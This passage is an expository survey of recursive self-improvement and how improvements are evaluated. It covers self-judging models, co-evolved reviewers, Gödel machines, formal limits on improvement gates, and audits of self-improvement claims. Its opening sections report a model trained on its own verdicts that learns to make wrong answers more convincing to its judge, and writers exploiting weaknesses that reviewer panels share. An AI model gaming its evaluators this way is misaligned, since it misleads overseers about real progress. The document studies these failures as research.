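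### A hidden audit of a self-judging model

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how correct a model's answers are after it trains on its own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each school mathematics question four times, then judged its answers without an answer key. Training favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. As an audit, Zhou also compared the final answers with the correct ones, but kept the results out of both the judging and the training.

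After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead, with the same training method and data, the judge's scores didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, which had taught the model to make its wrong answers more convincing, and not from the training method. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before, so the model hadn't simply learned to write more.

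The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let A be the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it accepts:

pass rate = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A leaves

gap = (1 − A)F − AM

| | Before training | After training |
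| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, A | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Wrong answers accepted, F | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Correct answers rejected, M | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| (1 − A)F | 0.515 | 0.723 |
| AM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Gap | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Almost all of the increase comes from F. The table's values for F and M are from the run with the mildest effect of the three, and the final gap averaged 0.735 across all three runs.

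The formula also explains why the gap was small when the model was accurate. F can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that discouraged reasoning. When the model could reason first, it got 84% of a related set of questions right, so the gap could be at most 0.16. The measured gap was 0.09. On a test of factual truthfulness where the model scored 89%, the judge was slightly too strict and the gap was −0.04.

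The judge was not necessarily reliable in the more accurate settings. After training with reasoning allowed, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but there were few wrong answers to accept. A self-improving system that moves on to harder problems would keep returning to the range where many of its answers are wrong and a large gap is possible.

The effect also varied between models. With a larger model from another family, Gemma, the judge's pass rate inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. A Llama model judged its own work more strictly from the start, and its gap grew less.

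### More judges, and a judge that answers first

Requiring several judges to agree does not prevent them from accepting wrong answers. Zhou used a panel of judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three judges did. In the run with the mildest effect, the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. The average after training was 65% over three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have passed about 47% in the mildest run, the product of their individual pass rates (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Their mistakes overlapped because all their verdicts depended on how plausible an answer looked.

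Using the panel's verdict as the training reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions when told to work out the answer for itself. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

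Under the matching rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it works independently, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. The judge could solve about 93% of the questions alone, so it should falsely accept less than about 7%. The 71.9% rate was about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently when Zhou merely asked it to. It was probably accepting solutions because they looked plausible. Writing its own answer first gave it something to compare, and the matching rule required it to reject any answer that differed, however plausible the solution looked.

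Zhou also used a stricter version of this check as the training reward. In this version, the judge never saw the model's answer. The check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so they did not inflate the score, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. This kind of score prevents false progress, but the model still has to find better answers before training can reward them.

The remedy also depends on the judge's ability. In a programming test, judges each selected one of 16 programs written for each problem. A judge with 8 billion parameters approved its selections 38 percentage points more often than they passed the real tests, and solving the problem first cut this gap to 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, solving first raised the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A system working near the limit of its ability may therefore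 lack a judge good enough to check it. Some useful work, such as writing a scientific paper, also has no single answer to match.

### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes on this harder kind of task by trying to improve the evaluator too. Each entry in its archive contains an agent that does the work (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a paper reviewer), and a meta-agent that can rewrite both. As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the results of an agent's descendants affect how often the search builds on it. Each evaluator stays frozen for an epoch, and a challenger can replace it only by doing better on an anchor, which for reviewers is a set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected. Each replacement erases the old evaluator's scores, and the system re-grades old work only when the search returns to it.

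To allow for luck, the system compares evaluators on the anchor using a cautious estimate of their success rate instead of the raw rate. For an evaluator that has been right S times and wrong F times, the estimate is the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A challenger that got 9 of 10 papers right scores about 0.64, so it doesn't replace a current reviewer that got 80 of 100 right and scores about 0.73.

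Erasing scores can mean a lot of re-grading, so the gaps between possible replacements of the evaluator keep doubling. In a run with 12,288 evaluations, the evaluator can be replaced after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192. Even if every replacement meant re-grading everything so far, this would add only 16,383 gradings, while allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require about 75 million. Erasing the old scores does seem to matter. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents, so the search mostly carried on as before.

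When the reviewer never changed, the writer ended up with all 75 of its test papers accepted, and from then on the score was no use for telling a better writer from a worse one. With replacements, reviewers did better on the anchor, and the writer kept facing new standards.

### Papers that reviewers accept

Iacob and colleagues compared their writers with a writer from a similar search in which the reviewer stayed fixed. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers judged them.

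| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-reviewer search | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Best co-evolved writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hand-written prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| From *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| From a search with fixed evaluation | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| The Red Queen system's own | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer took about five times as much searching as the fixed-reviewer one, but most of its advantage was already there after a similar amount of searching. The system's own reviewer didn't create that advantage, since without it the averages would be about 26% and 44%. The choice of baseline may have contributed, though. The fixed-reviewer writer had developed under the hand-written prompt, which accepted only 1% of its final papers, so its search probably had few successes to build on.

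A larger doubt is that the papers may have become more persuasive without becoming better. No human expert judged them, and Zhou's experiments show that a panel of language models can share a weakness that a writer learns to exploit. One of the four reviewers accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The rise to 40.5% is good evidence that the writers learned to satisfy reviewers they hadn't trained against, but weaker evidence that their research improved.

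### A grader on its own panel

The result for proofs was narrower. The anchor here was a set of proofs graded by human experts, and the agents wrote proofs for 20 Olympiad problems. Three automated graders scored each proof out of seven. One of them had evolved alongside the winning prover, so a reader could fairly object that the system helped grade its own work.

| Prover | Average grade, all three graders | Average without the system's own grader | Proofs with full marks, all three graders |
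| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| From fixed-grader search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best co-evolved prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The objection matters because the co-evolved prover comes first only when the system's own grader is included. Under the other two graders, it is level with the hand-built prover and still ahead of the one from the fixed-grader search. Judging from the averages, the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9 and the hand-built one about 4. With only 20 problems, the averages have standard errors of about 0.4, so none of these differences is reliable. The hand-built prover earned full marks more often.

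The system's own grader may still have been right. Its grades matched human grades better than the other two graders' did on a separate set of proofs, so it could have detected merits that they missed. Only human grading of the new proofs could show whether it was right.

### Did the better evaluator produce the better agent?

In programming, ordinary tests can check the result. The Red Queen system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests during its search. Its best agent, using little reasoning on each task, solved 23 of the 28 unseen tasks (82.1%) in a benchmark called DeepSWE, while the best agent from a search without the reviewer solved 21 (75.0%).

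The reviewer's role is unclear. Seven reviewers followed the initial one, and all but the last accepted at least 80% of the code that failed the tests. The last accepted 21%, but the search had found its best programming agent long before, when the reviewers were accepting almost everything, so their verdicts can't have guided the search much. Most of the accepted edits changed code that both the programmer and the reviewer used, so edits meant to improve the reviewer may have directly improved the programmer. The two extra tasks could also be due to luck.

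The last reviewer was better at spotting bad code, but it accepted only 35% of the code that passed the tests. Iacob and colleagues had chosen it for its performance on the anchor, and that performance carried over only partly to the new code that the search produced.

### What the anchor can measure

In a 2026 article about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain that the anchor keeps evaluators from drifting but also ties them to what the existing labels can measure. If the reviewers behind the anchor rejected an important paper, a new evaluator loses credit for recognising its value.

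They propose adding other objectives and using the anchor as a guardrail instead of the target. Their main example addresses the reviewers' leniency towards machine-written papers. When a reviewer is replaced, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective gives half its weight to recognising good papers in the anchor, a quarter to rejecting bad ones and a quarter to rejecting the collected papers.

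The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers in a test set and about 30% of the machine-written ones. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the best reviewer before the change. The objective corrected a bias that the anchor couldn't reveal, since the anchor contained no machine-written papers. But the researchers had to notice that bias and decide how to penalise it. Their rule treats every collected paper as one that should have been rejected, even if some were good.

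## Can any test reliably recognise an improvement?

Every evaluator described so far can be wrong. A mathematical proof is safer, because its conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. A system that changed itself only after proving the change was an improvement would seem to avoid mistaken evaluations.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out such a system on paper. The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the reward for each event. They also define utility, the quantity that the machine should maximise. In the standard version, utility is the total reward that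 the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E means the expected value given the current situation. The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the old code

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Continuing with the old code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the benefit of any better rewrite the machine might find later. The proof must also account for how the new code would affect all later rewrites. A better improver therefore counts as an improvement to the extent that it leads to more reward.

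The designer has to supply the utility function before the machine can prove anything. The machine may later change that function, but only if it proves the new one is better according to the old one. Nothing guarantees that the function reflects what the designer wants. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat it faster. The proofs also depend on what the axioms assume about the environment, including how probable its possible behaviours are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book, argues that these starting probabilities are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

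Some proofs should be easy to find. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is probably worth the brief time the change takes, and the machine could prove this without calculating either utility exactly. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some real improvements may have no proof.

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search could take more than three trillion years to give it that second. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to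 find a proof that doing so was worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this search by testing changes.

### Relying on a successor's proofs

Suppose a machine builds a helper that reasons from the same axioms, and the helper reports that it has proved some statement A. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains why the machine can't simply act on the report. The machine knows that A is provable from its axioms, but to conclude that A is true it also needs the statement "if A is provable from these axioms, then A is true". Löb's theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can prove that statement only if it can already prove A. The machine must therefore check the helper's proof line by line, even though it knows that the helper reasons correctly. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, matters for self-improvement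 because a machine designing a successor can't check proofs that the successor hasn't written yet. According to *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the machine also can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would have to be as smart as the successor to do so.

Weaver notes that a designer can fix the simplest cases by programming the machine to treat "A is provable" as permission to act on A, although harder cases remain. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two systems of logic that avoid the obstacle. The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. The paper sketches proofs that certain agents of this kind would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. But Demski and colleagues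 find one of these proofs unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, and the agent's trust in itself comes almost directly from that assumption. The obstacle is thus a serious problem for a Gödel machine but a much smaller one for the working systems in earlier sections, which don't need a proof before changing themselves.

### A program that is good only if rejected

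Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic test could recognise improvements perfectly, whatever method it used. They define four terms:

- The true score J(p) is how good a program p really is, whether or not anyone can compute it.
- A gate is a program that takes the current program p and a candidate q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q.
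- A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, meaning candidates with J(q) > J(p).
- A gate is complete if it accepts every real improvement.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both, even for a very simple true score. In their example, a program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually outputs 1 and stops, and it scores 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever.

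Let the current program p output 0, so that its true score is 0. For any gate, someone could write a candidate q that does the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

| The gate's verdict on q | Output of q | True score of q | The gate's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a program no better than p |
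| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The gate is wrong either way. The program q has to give the gate a copy of q's code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, even though their instructions may look circular, and programmers have long written simpler ones that print their own code.

The argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program does and that ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Their proof adds a way to build a candidate that defeats a particular gate. They also wrote their main theorems in Lean so that a computer can check them.

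### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

A self-improving system may not need to judge every candidate correctly. It might be enough to find one real improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that no search program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. In their counterexample, the list starts with a candidate q and then repeats the current program p forever. Candidate q runs the search program, then outputs 0 if the search program chose q and 1 if it didn't. If the search program chooses q, then q is no better than p. If it chooses anything else, or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list.

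Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and has at most a one in three chance of being wrong about any candidate. If it flips three coins, for example, it must give the right verdict for at least six of the eight possible sequences. An ordinary program could run the gate on all eight and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist.

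Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an improver to construct q, but the gate would still misclassify q if it appeared. An improver can also learn to predict a secret gate's outputs from its past ones. The theorems don't cover a gate that relies on human input, because such a gate isn't just a program, so they leave open whether people can judge updates reliably.

### What a time limit restores

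These proofs rely on programs that can run indefinitely, but real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues therefore define a bounded score, which gives a program 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run every candidate for up to T steps and return the first that scores higher than the current program. If the proposals arrive in time, the searcher finds an improvement in the bounded score whenever the list contains one, and it never chooses a program that isn't an improvement by that score.

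The self-referential trick no longer works because the candidate runs out of time. With a limit of 1,000 steps and 20 proposals, checking the whole list can take more than 20,000 steps. A candidate that must finish this check before it outputs anything will exceed the limit and score 0. The designer can set the limits as high as they like, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

The same method works for an agent that acts in a simulated world, if the world has finitely many actions and observations, a fixed time horizon, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. If the probabilities or rewards aren't exact fractions, a program can't always tell whether two scores are equal. A gate could then accept only candidates that score higher by a clear margin.

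### Rising scores and lost abilities

A perfect gate for the bounded score can still let a system get worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a sequence of programs, which the table illustrates for six tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks a program solves within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved late | Never solved | Bounded score | True score |
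| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting program | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates speeds up one task and loses the ability to solve another. The gate accepts them all because the lost answers would have arrived after the time limit anyway. By the end, the system has lost half its abilities, although none of the programs was built to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast such losses could grow if the improver adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

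This kind of decline is limited, though. Every task solved in time also counts towards the true score, so the bounded score can undercount successes but can never exceed the true score. After update 3, any change that raises the bounded score to 4 must therefore also raise the true score to at least 4. A rising score on a set of visible tests gives no such guarantee, because a program may memorise the answers, and the tests would then overcount its successes.

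### How much a cautious gate can accept

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. They show that every gate misjudges some candidate, but not that it misjudges many or that an ordinary improver would ever propose such a candidate. Moser and colleagues say that self-improvement remains possible and that people can build useful gates for restricted settings.

For example, if the current program is known to output 0, a gate could run each candidate for a million steps and accept only those that output 1. It would never accept a bad update, and it would accept every improvement that finished in time. The self-referential candidate would not finish in time, so the gate would reject it. Run without a time limit, that candidate would output 1, so the gate would have missed an improvement.

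Gates that require a proof, like the Gödel machine's, are also sound if their axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. It can still accept infinitely many others, just as there are infinitely many even numbers even though they leave out all the odd ones.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind for a programming system that can change the rules by which it runs programs. A person or a language model proposes a change along with a proof that it preserves the system's existing behaviour, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. The gate accepted a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Such a proof rules out a specified kind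 of damage but doesn't show that the new system is better, so a useless addition could also pass.

A gate that makes some mistakes can also be good enough. Suppose an improver proposes 100 changes, of which ten would each raise the true score by one point and 90 would each lower it by one. A gate that accepts 80% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones produces a net gain of 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points. If it accepts 10% of the bad changes instead, it produces a net loss of one point. Similarly, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that improvement is guaranteed for models that check their own reasoning if the checking errors stay within certain bounds.

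But the error rate may not stay constant. Zhou's self-judging model learned from the judge's verdicts during training and became better at getting wrong answers accepted. It had no access to the judge's code and didn't construct a self-referential program, so this kind of learning is a more realistic threat to a gate than the candidate in the proof.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another well-known result is that an improver's search method can beat another on average only when some arrangements of good and bad options are likelier than others. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Finding it takes 2.5 attempts on average, whatever order someone opens them in. If the prize is never in box 4 and is equally likely to be in any of the others, opening box 4 last takes two attempts on average, and opening it first takes three.

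Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if a search method does better than another on some problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well. Yampolskiy cites the theorem as an obstacle to searching through all possible designs for a mind, because the searcher would have no information for narrowing the search.

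Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for such a tie. The methods all tie only if, for any problem, every way of shuffling its scores among the candidates gives a problem that is as likely as the original. With four candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems and 65,535 ways to choose a set of one or more of them. If the problems in each set are equally likely, only 31 of those sets produce a tie.

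That count alone doesn't show which sets occur in practice, but Igel and Toussaint also prove that some common kinds of structure rule out a tie. In many real problems, for instance, similar candidates have fairly similar scores. Shuffling the scores could put the best candidate next to the worst, making the problem unrealistic. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) concludes that the theorem can be a poor guide when problems come from a restricted class with its own structure.

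Programs also have structure, which EURISKO's predecessor AM exploited through small edits and modern systems exploit through a language model's knowledge of code. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an improver from getting better at the problems it faces. But no improver can be better than another across all conceivable problems, so anyone who claims that one has improved has to specify, at least roughly, which problems count.

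### Scores that nobody can compute

The true score in Moser and colleagues' proof is well defined because every program either eventually outputs 1 or never does, even if nobody can find out which. The theorems depend on this, since without a true score there would be no real improvements for a gate to miss. They therefore show that a system can have an exact measure of improvement without an exact way to apply it, which is different from having no measure at all.

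More computing helps if the only difficulty is calculating the score. A test with a longer time limit detects more of the programs that eventually succeed, although no limit is long enough to detect them all. But more computing doesn't help if improvement hasn't been defined. In Yampolskiy's example, one program is better at chess and another at poker, so replacing either with the other doesn't count as an improvement until someone decides how much each game matters. Until then, a test that accepts only improvements would keep whichever program the system started with.

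## Do the gains compound or level off?

A gate that makes some mistakes can still leave a system better off after 100 proposals. In recursive self-improvement, each round is also supposed to make the next one more productive. Whether it does depends on how the size of the gains changes as the system's ability rises.

### When one gain feeds the next

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 on some scale, and the first round of improvement adds 10 points. If Aₜ is its ability after t rounds, a simple rule for all rounds is

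Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + 10 + k(Aₜ − 100)

Here k is how much each point already gained adds to the next gain. Under this rule, each gain is (1 + k) times the one before it. Gains compound if k is positive, stay the same size if it is zero, and shrink toward zero if it is between −1 and 0.

| k | First four gains | Ability after 3 rounds | Ability after 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 136 | 1,967 |
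| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 130 | 300 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 117.5 | 120 |

After three rounds, compounding growth is only six points ahead of steady growth, and a noisy test could easily miss the difference. After 20 rounds, compounding growth is more than six times as high as steady growth.

Two opposing effects determine k. It rises as the improver gets better and falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the first effect contributes 0.2 and the second −0.7, k is −0.5 and the gains die out, even though the improver got better in every round. A curve that levels off therefore doesn't show that the improver stopped improving.

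Improvement can also slow down without ever reaching a ceiling. The power law fitted to Lenski's bacteria implies that the fitness gain per generation is proportional to 1/w⁹, where w is fitness, so when fitness doubles, the gain per generation falls to 1/512 of what it was.

### Ninety-nine useless proposals

Asking how fast a system improves assumes that it improves at all, which is worth checking first. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a "null loop", which scores a starting system and 99 proposals on a fixed test and keeps any proposal that beats the best score so far. All 100 versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by luck.

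The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the starting system. The second has a one in three chance of being the best of the three versions scored so far, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the luck in each score follows a bell curve, the final score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the starting score. Suppose the test has 400 questions and every version has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The standard deviation is then 2.5 percentage points, so the measured score rises from about 50% to about 56%. The final version would still average 50% on a fresh test.

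The null loop's gains even seem to level off naturally. The first nine proposals produce an average gain of 1.5 standard deviations, and the other 90 add only one more. Anyone looking at the curve might conclude that the system had made its easy gains first.

The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent of the others'. In a real loop, the versions share code and answer the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. If they all had the same luck, the loop would accept nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point rather than an upper limit on false gains.

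AIDE²'s main run tested 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted an average of 4.3 rewrites per run, almost exactly what a null loop, in which scores differ only by noise, would accept, so the number of acceptances is no evidence of progress. The size of the gain is better evidence. The main run gained 0.075, while a null loop would gain only about 0.018 even if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.007, the top of the range that AIDE²'s developers treat as noise. The best evidence is still the final agent's gains on the four outside benchmarks.

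Researchers can also measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. An audit on fresh tasks removes the advantage of lucky scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that the auditor shares with the loop's own judge. Chen and colleagues express this as

false gain in the audit = λ × increase in the judge's bias

where λ is the share of the bias that the auditor has too. If a judge comes to overrate a system by 20 points and the auditor shares half of that bias, the audit will show ten points of false gain, however many new tasks it uses.

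### Making acceptance harder

A loop can also guard against luck through its promotion rule, which decides when a proposal replaces the current version. If the rule accepts 5% of useless proposals, it will accept about five out of 99. To keep the chance of accepting even one of the 99 below 5%, each can have only about a one in 2,000 chance of passing. With bell-curve noise, that raises the threshold from 1.6 standard deviations to 3.3. A real improvement then has to be twice as large to pass, or the test has to be four times as long.

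This correction is not enough if the loop keeps reusing one test and bases new proposals on earlier results, because the proposals can gradually adapt to that test's quirks. Chen and colleagues discuss REUSE, a promotion rule with a stated limit on errors under this kind of reuse. In live experiments, REUSE cut the share of false promotions to zero, compared with up to 20.7% under existing methods.

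Strict rules also reject real improvements that are too small to distinguish from noise. Even the rewrites that AIDE² accepted had average gains not far above the noise. As the available gains shrink, a strict rule may start rejecting every change, including useful ones.

### A better improver or an easier start?

Suppose an audit confirms that a system gained ten points in an early round and four in a later one. Both the improver and the system it was working on had changed between those rounds. The table gives two hypothetical explanations that fit these results equally well.

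| Improver and starting system | Did it happen in the run? | Gain if the improver never changed | Gain if the improver got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early improver, early system | yes | 10 | 10 |
| Later improver, later system | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Early improver, later system | no | 4 | 1 |
| Later improver, early system | no | 10 | 25 |

In the third column, the gain is smaller only because the later system is harder to improve. In the fourth, the later improver is much better, but the harder starting point hides this. Repeating the run doesn't help if each system always comes with its own improver, because the cases in the last two rows never happen.

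The swap test produces one of those missing rows by having both improvers work on copies of the same system. The copies must be identical, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so an early improver given the first system would look far worse than a later one given the second.

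Many studies, including the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps overall. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether a later improver would do better than an earlier one from the same starting system.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, distinguishes two versions of the swap test. One gives both improvers the same data, which tests how well each uses experience. The other lets each collect its own data with equal resources, which also tests how well each gathers experience. The survey adds that the later improver should produce a real gain as well as beat the earlier one. Otherwise, an improver that merely did less damage would count as progress.

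The earlier improver must also lack what the later one has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring an old copy of whatever holds that knowledge, such as the improver's memory, code or prompts. This is harder when the knowledge is in a model's weights and the improver is revising itself, because restoring the old weights also changes the system being revised.

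### What 90 studies tested

Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers run such tests. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 106 had appeared since the start of September. In total, 114 of the papers ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving.

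| Claim | Test that addresses it | Studies that reported the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The final system is better | tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over rounds | audits at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that claimed this (60%) |
| The result is repeatable | audits of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver got better | swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claimed this (15%) |

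Of the 26 studies claiming a better improver, 23 ran a relevant comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the proposed method. But only four studies compared earlier and later improvers starting from identical systems with equal budgets. Three more used identical systems without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run, and nine made some other comparison.

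The strict standard excludes the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* because its starting systems weren't identical. They all scored zero, but Chen and colleagues say that the experiment transferred the evolved task agent along with the meta agent. Transferring the evolved task agent alone had produced a much smaller gain, so this difference probably doesn't explain most of the result. The experiment is still weaker evidence than a true swap test would be.

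The census figures of 60% and 22% are probably too high. An AI assistant proposed the first set of classifications, and a human independently classified a random sample of 30 papers. They disagreed on 177 classifications, and a third reader sided with the human on 174. The sample included 22 of the studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. By the settled classifications, only 45% of those tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14% audited repeated runs.

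The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because an independent coder checked every study that claimed a better improver. But there are only 26 such studies, so the margin of error for the 15% runs from 6% to 34%. The census counts only what papers report, and it misses similar research that doesn't use the phrase. It shows how rarely researchers have tested for a better improver, but not how often they would find one if they did.

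### Two swap tests and their results

AIDE²'s developers call their swap test the ignition test. They began six new 50-step runs with the research agent from step 47 of the main run. In three of them, that agent also proposed the rewrites. In the other three, AIDE_human, the engineer-built agent that had driven the original run, proposed them. The comparison therefore meets a requirement in *From Grind to Grasp* that a successor be tested against the improver that produced it.

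The runs driven by the evolved agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those driven by AIDE_human with 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human, so it may have been faster without reaching a better result. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because three runs each are too few to establish either point. They say that more runs, with an external audit of each final agent, would be prohibitively expensive. The evolved agent showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

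The second test, reported in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gave a clearer result. The system improves a language model by generating training data, editing the model's instructions and tools, and training its weights. A scheduler chooses which of these to do next. After each block of work, called a term, a meta agent revises the scheduler's instructions. The same 35-billion-parameter model plays every role, so the ideas don't come from a stronger model.

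The researchers made two copies of one improved system and gave each the same budget for a second term. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2, nearly 50% more. The scores came from tests of programming, science and mathematics that the improvers couldn't see or change.

This is direct evidence that an improver got better at improving, but the gains still didn't compound. Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without them. The gain per term shrank in both cases, falling below about 1.5 points in the fourth term without revisions and in the fifth with them. In the recurrence above, the revisions would have made k less negative without making it positive.

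The gap between the two five-term runs widened every term, but after the first term the runs were working on different systems, so only the test in the second term isolates the improver. To establish that the revised improver's advantage was growing, Chen and colleagues would require repeated swap tests and an account of all the resources used. Tan and colleagues also count the meta agent's budget separately from the budget for improving the model, so the 2.3-point advantage doesn't show whether revising the improver was a better use of resources than running the original one for longer.

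The meta agent, the tests, and the rule for releasing a new version never change. The top level of the hierarchy is therefore a fixed improver, like the fixed outer loop in meta-learning.

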